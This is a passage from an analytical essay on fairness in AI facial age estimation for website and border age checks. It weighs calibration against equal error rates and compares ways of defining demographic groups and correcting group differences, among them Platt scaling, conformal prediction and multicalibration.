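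In an automatic age check, belief leads almost directly to action, because the stated probability alone decides who gets in. The objection therefore has less force here than against a score that a judge reads alongside a case file. Hellman's point about direction is still a good one, and it explains why an uncorrected shift is objectionable, since overestimating a group's ages benefits its adults but puts its children at risk.

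Only a perfect system would be calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so in practice an age estimate can't fully meet the standard that it "means the same for everyone". The argument therefore supports calibration for groups where there is some reason to expect a difference, and a regulator has to specify those groups.

### The children who get through

The argument for equal error rates is that a law to keep children off pornography sites should protect every child equally and leave adults equally free to use them. Yet Cognitec's older software let through a far larger share of 17-year-old girls from East Africa than of boys the same age from the same countries. Adults can likewise object if people from their group have to show documents more often than others of the same age.

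Hellman defends a narrower claim, about the ratio of the two error rates. The ratio can reflect how someone has weighed the two kinds of mistake. For example, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If courts applied that ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to black defendants, that would be obviously wrong.

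But Hellman doesn't treat unequal ratios as proof of unfairness, and the toy model shows why she is right. In the model, the probabilities are calibrated and the limit is 10 percent for everyone. The ratio of the minor acceptance rate to the adult referral rate is still almost nine times as high in a group that is one fifth minors as in one that is half minors, even though the operator weighs the two errors the same way in both groups.

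Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, particularly when the group has suffered discrimination. The recorded base rates may be inaccurate, or they may accurately reflect the effects of an earlier injustice, which the system would then carry into a new area of life. She calls this *compounding injustice*.

Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness altogether. He argues that a person has no reason to prefer belonging to the group with the lower rate, because a group's rate isn't something that happens to any individual.

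Suppose a site has 500 users aged 20 from one community and refers 54 percent of them. Then 500 pensioners from the same community join, and the software mistakes none of them for a child. The community's adult referral rate drops to 27 percent, although each 20-year-old is as likely to have to show a passport as before.

That answer is convincing for comparisons between all the adults of one group and all the adults of another, but much less so for comparisons between people of the same age. For example, Cognitec's high acceptance rate for 17-year-old girls from East Africa doesn't depend on how many pensioners are in the group.

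Long could answer that even this rate describes a class of girls, and that the software either misclassifies a particular girl or doesn't. But the probability of being a minor describes a class too. A 17-year-old is certainly a minor, and the "27 percent" attached to her is a fact about everyone who shares her estimate. If facts about classes can't justify a complaint, the arguments for calibration and for equal error rates both fail.

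When the software overestimates a group's ages, its adults can get through more easily without showing an ID card, but that benefit doesn't seem to make the site's failure to stop a 15-year-old in the group fair to her. Hellman makes a similar point about an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. The low grades help less skilled men who never took the exam, since they face weaker competition for jobs, but she denies that this benefit makes up for the unfairness to those who took it.

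The remaining complaint is that error rates at a given age differ between groups because the software estimates age less accurately for some faces than for others. If its estimates for a group are consistently too high or too low, correcting that shift resolves the complaint. Correcting for a wider spread in the estimates resolves it for the group's children, but under a cautious limit, more of the group's young adults are wrongly turned away.

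### Two people with the same face

Two 20-year-olds from different demographic groups scan their faces on the same website. Their faces are indistinguishable, the software works equally well on both groups, and both people get an estimated age of 19. Half of the website's users in the first person's group are minors, compared with a fifth in the second's. Calibration within groups therefore gives the first person a 27 percent probability of being a minor and the second an 8 percent probability. If the website requires a document when this probability exceeds 10 percent, only the first person has to show one.

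The argument against this result runs as follows:

- The two people have given the operator the same evidence about their ages.
- They differ only in the ages of other people who share their sex or origin.
- Nobody should carry a burden because of what other people of their sex or origin are like.

The operator should leave the group's age mix out of its age estimates. Using it is *statistical discrimination*, which means treating a person differently based on a generalisation about their group.

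Defenders of calibration within groups reply that the age mix is relevant evidence and that 27 and 8 percent are the right numbers. Hedden describes a version of the case in a footnote. The coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30 percent chance, so predictions can be calibrated within each room only if they take the room into account. He allows that some unfairness may be unavoidable here, but if one requirement has to go, he is inclined to give up blindness to group membership and keep calibration.

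Ignoring the age mix has a drawback, which the toy model can estimate. Suppose the site checks 1,000 people from each group, so that 35 percent of the total are minors. The table compares two ways of applying the 10 percent limit.

| | Half are minors: minors accepted | Half are minors: adults referred | One fifth are minors: minors accepted | One fifth are minors: adults referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
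| Each group's own age mix | 1.8% | 54% | 8.0% | 28% |
| One age mix for both groups | 3.7% | 42% | 3.7% | 42% |

With one age mix for both groups, the site accepts about 26 minors instead of 25 and refers about 540 of the 1,300 adults for document checks instead of 490. The true probability of being a minor at the cut-off changes from 10 percent for everyone to 17 percent in the group with more minors and 5 percent in the other. Calibration is meant to prevent this hidden unequal limit, but the error rates are now equal across the groups. These drawbacks would grow if the age mixes were further apart.

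A more general defence of using the age mix is that all evidence is statistical. The software learned to estimate age from other people's faces, so a 20-year-old who looks 17 is also disadvantaged by a generalisation about others. The operator can't avoid age mixes either, since turning an estimate into a probability requires one. A shop that relaxes its check on weekday mornings, when few teenagers come in, also uses a base rate, and hardly anyone would object.

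Still, a face and a group bear on a person's age differently. A person's face looks as it does partly because of their age. If the 20-year-old were 40, the estimate would almost certainly be higher, but the share of minors in the group would be practically unchanged. The same is true of the share of minors on weekday mornings, so this can't be the whole explanation. Demographic groups also have a history of discrimination, which weekday mornings don't. And people can come back at another time, but a woman can't stop being a woman to pass a check.

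Hedden mentions a case that is in tension with his footnote about unlabelled coins. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at his club, and a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. If she relied on the share of Black men there who were staff, the statistics may have supported her belief that he worked there. Hedden grants that there seems to be something morally objectionable about such a belief, even if nobody acts on it.

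Base rates for a group can also be wrong in a predictable direction. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state pointed to higher rates of drunk driving among young men. Justice William Brennan suspected that the police arrested reckless young men while their female counterparts were "chivalrously escorted home". Age checks could skew records in the same way. Staff who challenge one group more often will catch more of its minors, and an estimate of the group's age mix based on those catches will send still more of the group for checks.

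The age mix also harms minors. If the two 20-year-olds in the example were instead 16-year-olds who both got an estimate of 19, the site would stop the one whose group has many minors and accept the one whose group has few. The accepted child would lose protection because most of the site's users of the same sex or origin are adults.

### Which objections reach the instrument

Hellman separates two ways of using race in a prediction. A system can generalise about a racial group, or it can use race to interpret other evidence. She borrows an example of the second from software that detects fake profiles on a social network. An unusual name is a warning sign where most people share a small stock of names, but not in Native American cultures that value unique names. Software that doesn't account for this difference will flag real people as fakes.

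Correcting for the shift and spread of the software's errors within a group helps an operator interpret its estimates correctly. If the software overestimates ages in a group, an estimate of 19 points to a lower true age there, and a fair operator should know that. Adjusting for the group's age mix, by contrast, relies on a generalisation about its members, however accurately the software estimates their ages.

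| Objection | Correcting shift | Correcting spread | Adding the age mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| It judges people by how many others in their group are minors | No | No | Yes |
| It can push error rates at a given age further apart | No | Yes, for adults | Yes |
| It applies a group average to people whose faces the software reads differently | Yes | Yes | No |

As the last row indicates, correcting the estimates can also be unfair to individuals. Suppose the software overestimates the ages of one group by a year on average, and two people from different groups have the same face. Both get an estimate of 19, but the correction gives one a probability of 50 percent and the other 27 percent. The software might have judged the first person's age correctly without the correction.

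So the correction is also a generalisation, about how the software handles a group's faces. Better training could remove the need for it wherever the cause is visible in the face, but training could not give two groups the same age mix.

Young adults who are asked for a document because the spread was corrected also have a fair complaint, but it is about the quality of the software. Stating a more confident probability than the evidence supports would spare them this check, but it would also let more of the group's children through.

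### Websites and borders

A child wrongly classed as an adult at the border may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, which is far worse than a needless document check on a website. *UK: Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum*, a 2026 open letter from Human Rights Watch and 62 other organisations, cites research suggesting that officials already misidentify children as adults and in some cases deport them.

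The stakes most directly affect the limit. If accepting a minor is $k$ times as bad as referring an adult, the operator should refer anyone whose probability of being a minor is above $1/(k+1)$. With $k = 9$ the limit is 10 percent, and with $k = 99$ it is 1 percent. Hellman makes the same point with a juror who is 75 percent sure that one man punched another. The same evidence is enough to find the man liable in a civil case but not to convict him of a crime, because a wrong verdict is worse in a criminal case.

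Correcting the instrument is still important under a stricter limit. With the limit at 1 percent in the toy model, the check accepts 0.05 percent of the minors in the baseline group and 0.26 percent in an uncorrected group whose estimates are a year too old. The gap is fivefold, up from threefold at 10 percent, though it involves far fewer children. At the stricter limit, the check also refers 90 percent of the baseline group's 20-year-olds. That would be tolerable at a border if referral meant a careful assessment in suitable housing, but it would be absurd at a supermarket checkout.

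Someone also has to choose $k$. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should study how decisions affect people's welfare across and within groups. A website may count a referred adult as a lost customer. The referral takes a minute for an adult with a passport at hand, but an adult with no passport, driving licence or credit card can't get in at all. If such people are concentrated in one group, even equal referral rates would harm that group more.

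Operators can change the consequences of an error as well as respond to them. Hellman agrees with the legal scholar Sandra Mayson that a higher rate of false alarms matters less if an alarm brings help instead of detention. Hedden, too, would often leave an accurate prediction unchanged and intervene elsewhere, for example in the thresholds. In an age check, this could mean offering a free alternative to people without documents, or requiring officials to house anyone of doubtful age apart from both adults and younger children.

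The stakes seem to change which criterion should govern the decision. On a website, where a mistaken referral usually does little harm, there is a good case for correcting the instrument, using one age mix and accepting some extra document checks. The hidden difference in limits remains, but that is less bad than giving a child weaker protection because of who else uses the site.

Equal error rates across groups aren't enough to make age assessment at a border fair. Hellman distinguishes comparative fairness, which concerns how people are treated relative to one another, from non-comparative fairness, which concerns whether each person gets the treatment they are owed. A 16-year-old has a claim not to share a room with unknown adults, however 16-year-olds from other countries are treated. A system that wrongly classed a fifth of the children in every group as adults would have equal error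 rates but could still violate that claim thousands of times.

A ceiling on the minor acceptance rate fits the claim better, if it applies at each age and in every group. Meeting the ceiling depends on $s_g$, how the software's estimates scatter for people of a known age, and not on $m_g$. Officials would need to test the system on pictures like those they take at the border, but they would not need to know how many of the people arriving from each country are children. A 16-year-old boy would not be less protected just because most of his compatriots are grown men.

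## Which groups to use and how a system would know them

Correcting age estimates for a group's shift or spread requires defining the groups. NIST sorts faces by region of birth and Yoti by skin tone. Persona, an American identity-verification company, uses self-reported race. All three also separate women and men. The choice matters because a Kenyan woman and a Tamil woman may have equally dark skin, but the software may overestimate the age of only one of them.

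| Category | What it measures | Usual source | Possible link with visible ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Colour of the skin, or its reaction to sunlight | A rater looking at a photograph, or an instrument held to the skin | Sun damage; how clearly features show in a picture |
| Self-reported race | The group a person identifies with | The person | Inherited features, which vary widely within a race |
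| Region of birth | Where a person was born | Official records | Inherited features, climate, living conditions |
| Sex | Female or male | An identity document or the person | Age at puberty, facial hair, make-up |

Near age 18, sex probably has the clearest biological link to how old someone looks, since girls on average reach puberty a year or two before boys. Sun damage matters less because few 17-year-olds have much of it.

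An estimator's errors also depend on its training data. Yoti (2025) reports that differences in average error between groups correlate strongly with how well its training data represents them. A useful category would therefore separate faces that a product's training data represents well from those it represents poorly, and the category a company publishes may not do this. Yoti reports its results by skin tone, but it collected pictures in Nairobi to improve its coverage of particular groups. Those pictures will probably help more with Kenyan faces than with equally dark faces from southern India.

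### Why NIST uses region of birth

The records behind NIST's photographs give country of birth but not ethnicity, so Hanaoka and colleagues use country of birth as a proxy. They keep only countries where birthplace is a fairly reliable sign of ethnicity, leaving out the United Kingdom, France and the United States because these have had a lot of immigration from other continents. They group the remaining countries into regions, which gives them larger samples.

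Hanaoka and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in grouping people by country or region. A country can contain many ethnic groups (in Nigeria, the Hausa make up 30 percent of the population, and the Yoruba and Igbo about 15 percent each), and grouping by region obscures these differences further. Some people also have ancestors from elsewhere, though the researchers expect this to matter little if such people are few.

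They add that if accuracy depended on region, the next step would be to analyze it by country. Accuracy does depend on region, but their sample has only 316 West African boys aged 17, from eight countries. That is about 40 per country, too few to measure an error rate of a few percent.

Hanaoka and colleagues give three reasons for not sorting their photographs by the Fitzpatrick scale instead:

- It doesn't measure pigmentation accurately, because dermatologists designed it to describe how easily skin burns.
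- A dermatologist is supposed to determine the type by examining the person. A photograph is a poor substitute, since the colour in it depends on the lighting, the camera and the screen.
- Skin tone is only one of many visible features that software can use, along with cheekbones, jaws, noses, lips and eyelids.

The last reason matters most for choosing a category. In face recognition, many algorithms wrongly match different people more often if they come from West Africa or China, whatever their skin tone, and Hanaoka and colleagues attribute this to gaps in training data. A test by skin tone alone would put many Chinese faces in the same group as European ones and could miss the problem. But region of birth can't replace skin tone entirely, because comparing regions can't isolate the effect of skin tone on missed matches. Hanaoka and colleagues note that skin tone is related to these errors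 because some skin is harder to photograph well.

### Reading skin tone from a photograph

The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Yoti (2022) merged them into three bands (I–II, III–IV and V–VI). In 2025 it described a three-point scale from lightest to darkest, which its research team applied mostly by hand and partly with software. Broad bands leave fewer borderline cases, but they can hide an error that affects only the darkest skin.

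The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades. A rater picks the shade that best matches the skin, so the scale describes colour directly instead of inferring it from sunburn. It also distinguishes more dark shades than Fitzpatrick does. The scale resolves NIST's first objection but not the other two. Lighting still affects the colour a rater sees in a photograph, and the shade doesn't describe any other feature of the face.

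Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, provide some evidence on how much photographs distort skin colour. They tested whether automatic labels stay the same across different pictures of one person. A scheme with four groups based on skin colour often put the same person in different groups, and was much less consistent for some groups than for others. Classifiers that sorted people as Asian, Black, Indian or White were more consistent.

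This doesn't show that the ethnic labels are more accurate, because a classifier that called everyone White would be perfectly consistent. The best ethnicity classifiers also had an advantage in consistency because they were built on face recognition models, which are trained to treat different pictures of the same person alike. Still, the skin tone labels changed far more between two photographs of a person than skin tone itself does. A correction based on them could give the same customer different probabilities of being a minor indoors and outdoors.

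Measuring skin colour with an instrument can avoid the problem of lighting. According to Persona, the US Department of Homeland Security combines self-reported race with readings from colour-calibrated photometers. This method works in a laboratory, where staff can hold a device to a volunteer's skin, but not for someone at home with a phone.

Persona used self-reported race in its tests to avoid bias from such technical factors. Its four groups, Black, White, South Asian and East Asian, are also broad. "East Asian" covers all Asian populations outside the Indian subcontinent, so it combines Koreans with Indonesians, whom NIST separates. For "White", Persona follows the US Census Bureau, which has long included people from the Middle East, so a Syrian teenager and a Norwegian one could be in the same group.

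We can't yet tell which category best explains the errors, because NIST, Yoti and Persona label different sets of pictures. Persona's own results give race for one set and Fitzpatrick skin type for another, in which only 206 of 2,222 samples were in the two darkest types. A proper comparison would need all these labels on the same faces.

### Knowing the group when a stranger is checked

When testing a system, a developer can get people's sex or region from records or by asking volunteers, who have little reason to lie. An operator checking a stranger's age has only the person's face and whatever they choose to say. A passport would show the person's sex and often their place of birth, but it would also show their date of birth, so there would be no need to estimate their age.

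Asking people to declare their group invites false answers. In the earlier pooled example of two equal groups, among people with an estimate of 19, 27 percent of those in group A and 50 percent of those in group B are minors. The share is higher in group B because its estimates are a year too old. Suppose a website asks people for their group, and everyone answers honestly except the 16-year-olds in group B, who claim to be in A. Among people with an estimate of 19 who say they are in A, 51 percent are now minors, but the system still reports 27 percent.

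Adults in group B also have a reason to claim to be in A, since it could spare them a document check. If everyone claims to be in A, the true share of minors is 38 percent, the same as if the site had never asked. People may not know at first which answer helps them, but on a website they can often try both.

The alternative is to infer the group from the face. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues found that FairFace, a widely used classifier, assigned faces to the correct one of four ethnic groups 82 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Their own best models reached about 92 to 95 percent. FairFace and the best models identified sex more accurately, at about 96 to 99 percent. These datasets consist largely of pictures of celebrities, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy for teenagers, whose faces may show their sex less clearly.

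An inferred label also adds no information that isn't already in the picture. If a classifier can tell from a face that someone belongs to group B, a better-trained age estimator could use the same features to avoid overestimating that person's age. Inferring the group is therefore most useful to an operator who has bought a finished product and can't retrain it. That operator might have to add a component derived from face recognition, even though customers accept the age check because it doesn't recognise them. Data protection law may also restrict the inference.

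### What wrong labels do to the probabilities

Suppose that the labels in the pooled example are right 80 percent of the time in both groups, whatever a person's age. The people labelled A are then a mixture of four parts A to one part B. Using the heights of the two groups' bell curves at an estimate of 19, the share of minors among them is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.325 + 0.2 \times 0.607}{0.8 \times 1.207 + 0.2 \times 1.213} \approx 0.32$$

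The top line counts the 16-year-olds and the bottom line counts everyone. For people labelled B, the same calculation gives 45 percent. The table shows the result for other levels of accuracy and the average probability that true members of each group receive.

| Labels that are right | Labelled A | Labelled B | Average for members of A | Average for members of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 50% | 27% | 50% |
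| 95% | 28% | 49% | 29% | 48% |
| 80% | 32% | 45% | 34% | 43% |
| 50% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

When group labels are 80 percent accurate, most of the benefit of separate calibration is lost. The averages for the two groups differ by less than 10 points, when they should differ by 23. A member of group B whom the system labels A gets 32 percent instead of the correct 50, and an operator with a limit of 40 percent would let that person in. At 95 percent accuracy, fewer people are mislabelled, but the error for each is slightly larger, with a mislabelled member of B getting 28 percent.

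These figures assume that the developer calculated the probabilities using the same imperfect labels. If the developer had used accurate labels in the laboratory, the system would output 27 and 50 percent, but the true shares in use would be 32 and 45 percent.

Matching the labels fixes that discrepancy, but the system is then calibrated only for people *labelled* A and people *labelled* B. An auditor who uses the same classifier will find nothing wrong. Only an auditor who knows people's actual groups will see that members of B get probabilities that are too low.

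Labelling errors affect small groups more. If group B makes up a tenth of 1,000 customers and the labels are 95 percent accurate, 95 people are correctly labelled B and 45 are wrongly labelled B. Among people with an estimated age of 19, half of the actual members of B are minors, but only 43 percent of those labelled B are.

Wrong labels in a test set also hide differences in error rates. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues derive the size of this bias. Write $r_g$ for the true minor acceptance rate of group $g$. The rate measured for people labelled $g$ differs from it by

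$$\sum_{h \neq g} P(\text{group } h \mid \text{label } g)\,(r_h - r_g)$$

When people from another group $h$ are mislabelled as members of a group, they move that group's measured rate towards the rate for $h$. If two groups of equal size have rates of 8 and 1 percent, labels that are 80 percent accurate produce measured rates of 6.6 and 2.4 percent, so an eightfold difference appears to be less than threefold.

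An evaluator who knows how often the classifier confuses the groups can estimate the true rates, though with wider margins of uncertainty. This corrects the group averages but doesn't identify who was mislabelled, so it doesn't help someone whose age is being checked. The method also assumes that, within a group, labelling mistakes are unrelated to the age estimator's mistakes, but a dim photograph could easily cause both by making skin look darker and age harder to judge.

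### People whom the categories fit badly

The software may make the same errors on a girl born in London to Somali parents as on girls born in Somalia. A correction applied only to people born in East Africa would miss her, and a girl born in Nairobi to Chinese parents would get a correction meant for other faces. Region of birth works best as a category in a test that leaves such people out, as NIST's largely does, but an operator can't leave them out of an age check.

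For people of mixed ancestry, there may be no correct group label. If one of a girl's parents belongs to group A and the other to group B, the software might overestimate her age by half a year. In the toy model, her probability of being a minor at an estimate of 19 would then be 38 percent, which differs from the figure for either group. But the error could also be a full year or zero, and a tester could not find out using any of Persona's four groups.

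The same is true of Indigenous Australians, who have no obvious place among those groups. In Australia's government trial, Persona's software estimated that a 15-year-old Indigenous participant was 62. Persona treats this as an outlier. One case can't establish a pattern, but a developer can't check for one without recording the group.

For transgender people, the sex on a document, the sex they declare and the sex a classifier infers may all differ. The correction for shift and spread should depend on the facial features that affect the software's estimate, and these may depend on whether someone went through puberty before taking hormones. NIST, Yoti and Persona publish results only for female and male, so it is unclear whether either correction would fit, or which one. Asking people about this could also force them to disclose something private just to enter a website.

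Combining categories makes these difficulties worse. Dividing each of NIST's twelve groups by Yoti's three skin tones would make 36 groups. Labelling errors also add up. On one of the datasets that Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues used, FairFace identified ethnicity correctly 88 percent of the time and sex 96 percent of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, it got both right for about 85 percent of people.

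Sex is the only one of these categories that an operator could plausibly infer with few mistakes, and even that inference needs testing on teenagers. But a correction by sex alone would treat all girls alike, although Cognitec's older software accepted far more 17-year-old girls from East Africa than from Eastern Europe.

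## Ways to correct group differences

Some corrections require a customer's demographic group during the check. Others use the group only while the developer builds the software, and a few never use it. Operators can also leave the estimates alone and set one high challenge age for everyone. Most experiments with these corrections concern tasks other than age estimation, especially matching two pictures of the same person, so their results are only a rough guide.

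### Subtracting a group's shift

The developer scans people of known age from each group, calculates the group's average signed error and subtracts it from every later estimate for that group. This takes little data. If a group's errors have a standard deviation of two years, 100 people from that group are enough to measure the average to within about 0.4 years.

When groups differ only by a shift, this correction equalises both error rates but disadvantages young adults whom the software had estimated to be older.

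A single correction for each group can still fail because the software's average error changes with age. If the software overestimates the age of a group's 17-year-olds by two years and underestimates the age of its 50-year-olds by two years, the average error over both ages is zero and the correction does nothing. The developer should therefore measure the average error near the legal age.

### A separate calibration curve for each group

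A calibration curve converts an estimated age into a probability of minority. *Platt scaling* uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$P(\text{under 18} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - bx)}}$$

Here $x$ is the estimated age, and the developer fits $a$ and $b$ separately for each group, using people of known age. The formula can correct both shift and spread. In the toy model, the baseline group has $a = 18$ and $b = 1$, the group whose estimates are a year too old has $a = 19$ and $b = 1$, and the group with a standard deviation of three years has $a = 8$ and $b = 0.44$.

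*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability of being a minor never rises as estimated age goes up. The developer sorts people by estimated age and, wherever the share of minors rises from one person to the next, merges the neighbours and gives them their average. Suppose six people have estimated ages from 15 to 20 and are, in that order, minor, minor, adult, minor, adult and adult. The method merges the third and fourth and assigns probabilities of 100, 100, 50, 50, 0 and 0 percent. It can follow an irregular curve that Platt scaling would miss, but it needs more data, since six people are too few to justify a probability of zero.

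Either method calibrates age estimates within groups if the developer fits it to people like those the operator will check, but the correction then also reflects each group's age mix. A developer who wants to correct only the software's errors can weight every group's sample to the same age mix before fitting the curve.

*FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) tested a separate calibration curve for each of four ethnic groups in face matching. The average calibration error across the groups, where zero is perfect, was 6.4 with one shared curve and 1.2 with separate curves.

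Fitting a separate calibration curve for each group can still increase differences in error rates between groups. Brown and Russell repeated the comparison with newer recognition models, at a threshold where the system wrongly matched 0.1 percent of non-matching pairs. With one model, the gap between ethnic groups in the share of genuine matches recognised rose from 9.9 percentage points before correction to 20.6 with a curve for each group. The gap also widened with two other models.

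A curve that only rises or only falls keeps the members of a group in their original order. It can correct the probabilities, but it can't help the software distinguish a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old in the same group.

### Separate challenge ages

An operator can instead set a ceiling on the minor acceptance rate and choose each group's challenge age to meet it. For example, two groups' estimates might both have a standard deviation of 2.5 years, with no shift in one group and a shift of two years too old in the other. A ceiling of about 0.8 percent for 16-year-olds then requires a challenge age of 22 for the unshifted group and 24 for the shifted one. At those ages, the check refers 79 percent of 20-year-olds in both groups. A challenge age of 24 for everyone would refer 95 percent of the unshifted group's 20-year-olds, so in this example separate challenge ages reduce adult referrals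 while still meeting the ceiling.

A group with no shift but a wider spread, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, needs a challenge age of 24.4 to meet the same ceiling. At that threshold, the check refers 90 percent of the group's 20-year-olds.

Face matching has a similar trade-off. In one of Salvador and colleagues' tests, where the overall false match rate was 1 percent, the rates for different groups differed from it by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced this difference to about one point. But in Brown and Russell's tests, separate thresholds widened the gap between groups in the share of genuine matches recognised from 9.9 to 21.1 points.

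*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that for a variety of fairness requirements on overlapping groups, the best correction is a threshold rule with one adjustable number per group. An operator correcting for two sexes and six regions would therefore need eight numbers, not a separate threshold for each of the twelve combinations. This protects each sex and each region, but a combination such as East African girls needs its own requirement and number.

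### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adds a safety margin whose size comes from observed errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. For an age check, the steps are:

1. Scan people of known age whose pictures the developer did not use for training.
2. Record by how many years each estimate exceeds the true age.
3. Find the margin that 95 percent of these errors stay within.
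4. Subtract the margin from each new estimate to get a minimum age, and accept the person if it is at least 18.

At least 95 percent of new people will then be at least as old as their stated minimum age, provided they resemble the people in the test. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) notes that this *coverage* guarantee applies to the population as a whole. In the example with shifts of zero and two years and equal numbers from each group, the margin is about 5.4 years, which gives coverage of 98.5 percent in the unshifted group but only 91.5 percent in the other.

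The simplest remedy is to run the procedure on each group separately, a method that *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) traces to the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk. This changes the margins to 4.1 and 6.1 years and gives both groups 95 percent coverage. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), the coverage guarantee is exact even for small samples if the groups don't overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* extends exact coverage to overlapping groups, such as women and East Africans, by adding randomness to the procedure.

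"Exact" here means on average over the samples a developer might draw. With 100 people from a group, a particular developer's coverage could easily be anywhere from 90 to 98 percent. Guaranteeing 99 percent coverage requires at least 99 people from each group, since with fewer no finite margin is wide enough. Some faster methods give weaker guarantees for small groups. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a basic result in which the possible shortfall is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so it is twelve times as large for a group that makes up a twelfth of the population as for the whole population.

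To protect children in a demographic group, the developer has to require coverage among the group's minors, not just across the whole group. If 5 percent of a group's customers are minors, a system could accept every one of them and still meet a 95 percent coverage guarantee for the group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) can guarantee coverage for minors because its groups can depend on a person's true age as well as their features. A 95 percent guarantee for a group's minors limits their acceptance rate to 5 percent, so the method becomes a way to choose a separate challenge age for each group.

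Some evidence comes from age assessment, though not on group gaps for faces. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (2026) applies conformal prediction to collarbone scans. At 90 percent coverage, one of 38 minors got a minimum age above 18. For faces, one of the models in *FlowSDR* (2026) produced age ranges that contained the true age 93.8 percent of the time, against a target of 95 percent. The ranges averaged 42.5 years, which would be too wide to be useful at a checkout. That model used simple measurements of edges and colours, so a commercial estimator should need much narrower ranges.

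### Better training data and penalties

Before the software reaches an operator, the developer can also try to remove the differences by rebalancing the training data. The developer counts the pictures for each combination of group and age, collects more where there are few or gives the existing ones more weight, and then retrains the model. This can reduce both shift and spread, which no correction to finished estimates can do. Most of the burden falls on the developer, though groups that the old data favoured may lose a little accuracy.

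*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) tested rebalancing on software that classifies gender. The rebalanced model correctly classified 63.2 percent of women in their sixties, compared with 57.9 percent for a model trained on the FairFace pictures, but its accuracy for white women was slightly lower, at 78.5 percent compared with 79.2.

Balancing data across groups doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. David and colleagues balanced their age data by age, gender and country, but their estimator was still more accurate for men than for women. They suspect cosmetics are part of the reason. A data set 40 percent larger, with more data of every kind, cut the average error by about 0.6 years.

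Developers can also penalise gaps between groups during training. A model normally learns by minimising its average error, and the developer adds the gap between groups, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the quantity being minimised. Only the training pictures need group labels. Suppose the average errors for two groups are 2.0 and 3.0 years. With a weight of 1, the total is 2.5 for the average plus 1.0 for the gap, or 3.5. A model with errors of 2.8 and 2.9 years has a lower total, 2.95, so training favours it, although it reduces the worse-served group's error by only 0.1 years and increases the other's by 0.8. Brown and Russell call such results "leveling down" and recommend judging a system by its worst-served group instead.

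The developer also has to choose which difference between groups to penalize. Penalizing differences in average estimated age would push the model to misjudge people's ages whenever one group really is younger. The developer can avoid this by penalizing differences in error across groups among people of the same age.

Training penalties for group gaps don't always reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors* (2022) tested them on software that sorts faces into three age bands: under 31, 31 to 60, and over 60. Accuracy improved with every penalty for gender gaps and with all but one for ethnic gaps. The bands are too broad to show much about mistakes at age 17. In tests on other kinds of data, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that penalties could preserve more accuracy than corrections made after training, but usually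 left larger gaps.

### Multicalibration by repeated correction

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a procedure for making probabilities calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. It can start from the probabilities of a finished product:

1. List the groups, and divide the probabilities into narrow bands, such as 25 to 35 percent.
2. For one group and one band, compare the average stated probability with the share of people who are minors. Skip combinations with too few people.
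3. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, add it to the stated probability of everyone in that group and band.
4. Go on to the next combination, and keep going round until a full pass finds nothing to correct.
5. Give everyone in the same band the band's average probability.

Repeating the correction matters because each round moves people into new bands. Suppose the software outputs 30 percent for everyone in four equally large groups, and the developer lists only the two sexes and two regions. The percentages in the table are invented.

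| | Stated at first | After correcting by sex | After correcting by region | True share of minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East African women | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| East African men | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| East European women | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| East European men | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Forty percent of all the women are minors, so the procedure raises the women's estimate to 40 percent and lowers the men's to 20. The East Africans in the 40 percent band are now all women, and half of them are minors, so the procedure raises their estimate again. It ends with the right figure for each combination of sex and region, although the developer never listed the combinations. If the errors for the combinations cancel out within each sex and each region, however, the procedure leaves them uncorrected.

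The procedure has to stop because every correction brings the probabilities closer to the true ones. Correcting a share $w$ of the population by $\delta$ reduces the average squared distance from the truth by $w\delta^2$. If each correction covers at least 1 percent of people and moves their probabilities by at least five percentage points, it reduces this average by at least 0.000025. The average starts at no more than 1, so the procedure makes at most 40,000 corrections, and usually far fewer.

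A developer who repeatedly checks the same few thousand people may correct chance patterns. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have the procedure submit its current average for each combination. The procedure receives a new figure only if that average is clearly wrong, so less information about the sample's quirks reaches it.

### Does the finished software still use the group?

Depending on how the developer defined the groups, the operator may need information about a customer beyond the picture. The code in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores each correction as a rule for one group and one interval of probabilities. To apply a rule for people born in East Africa, the operator has to know where the customer was born, but the picture is enough if the group is defined by a pattern that software can find in it.

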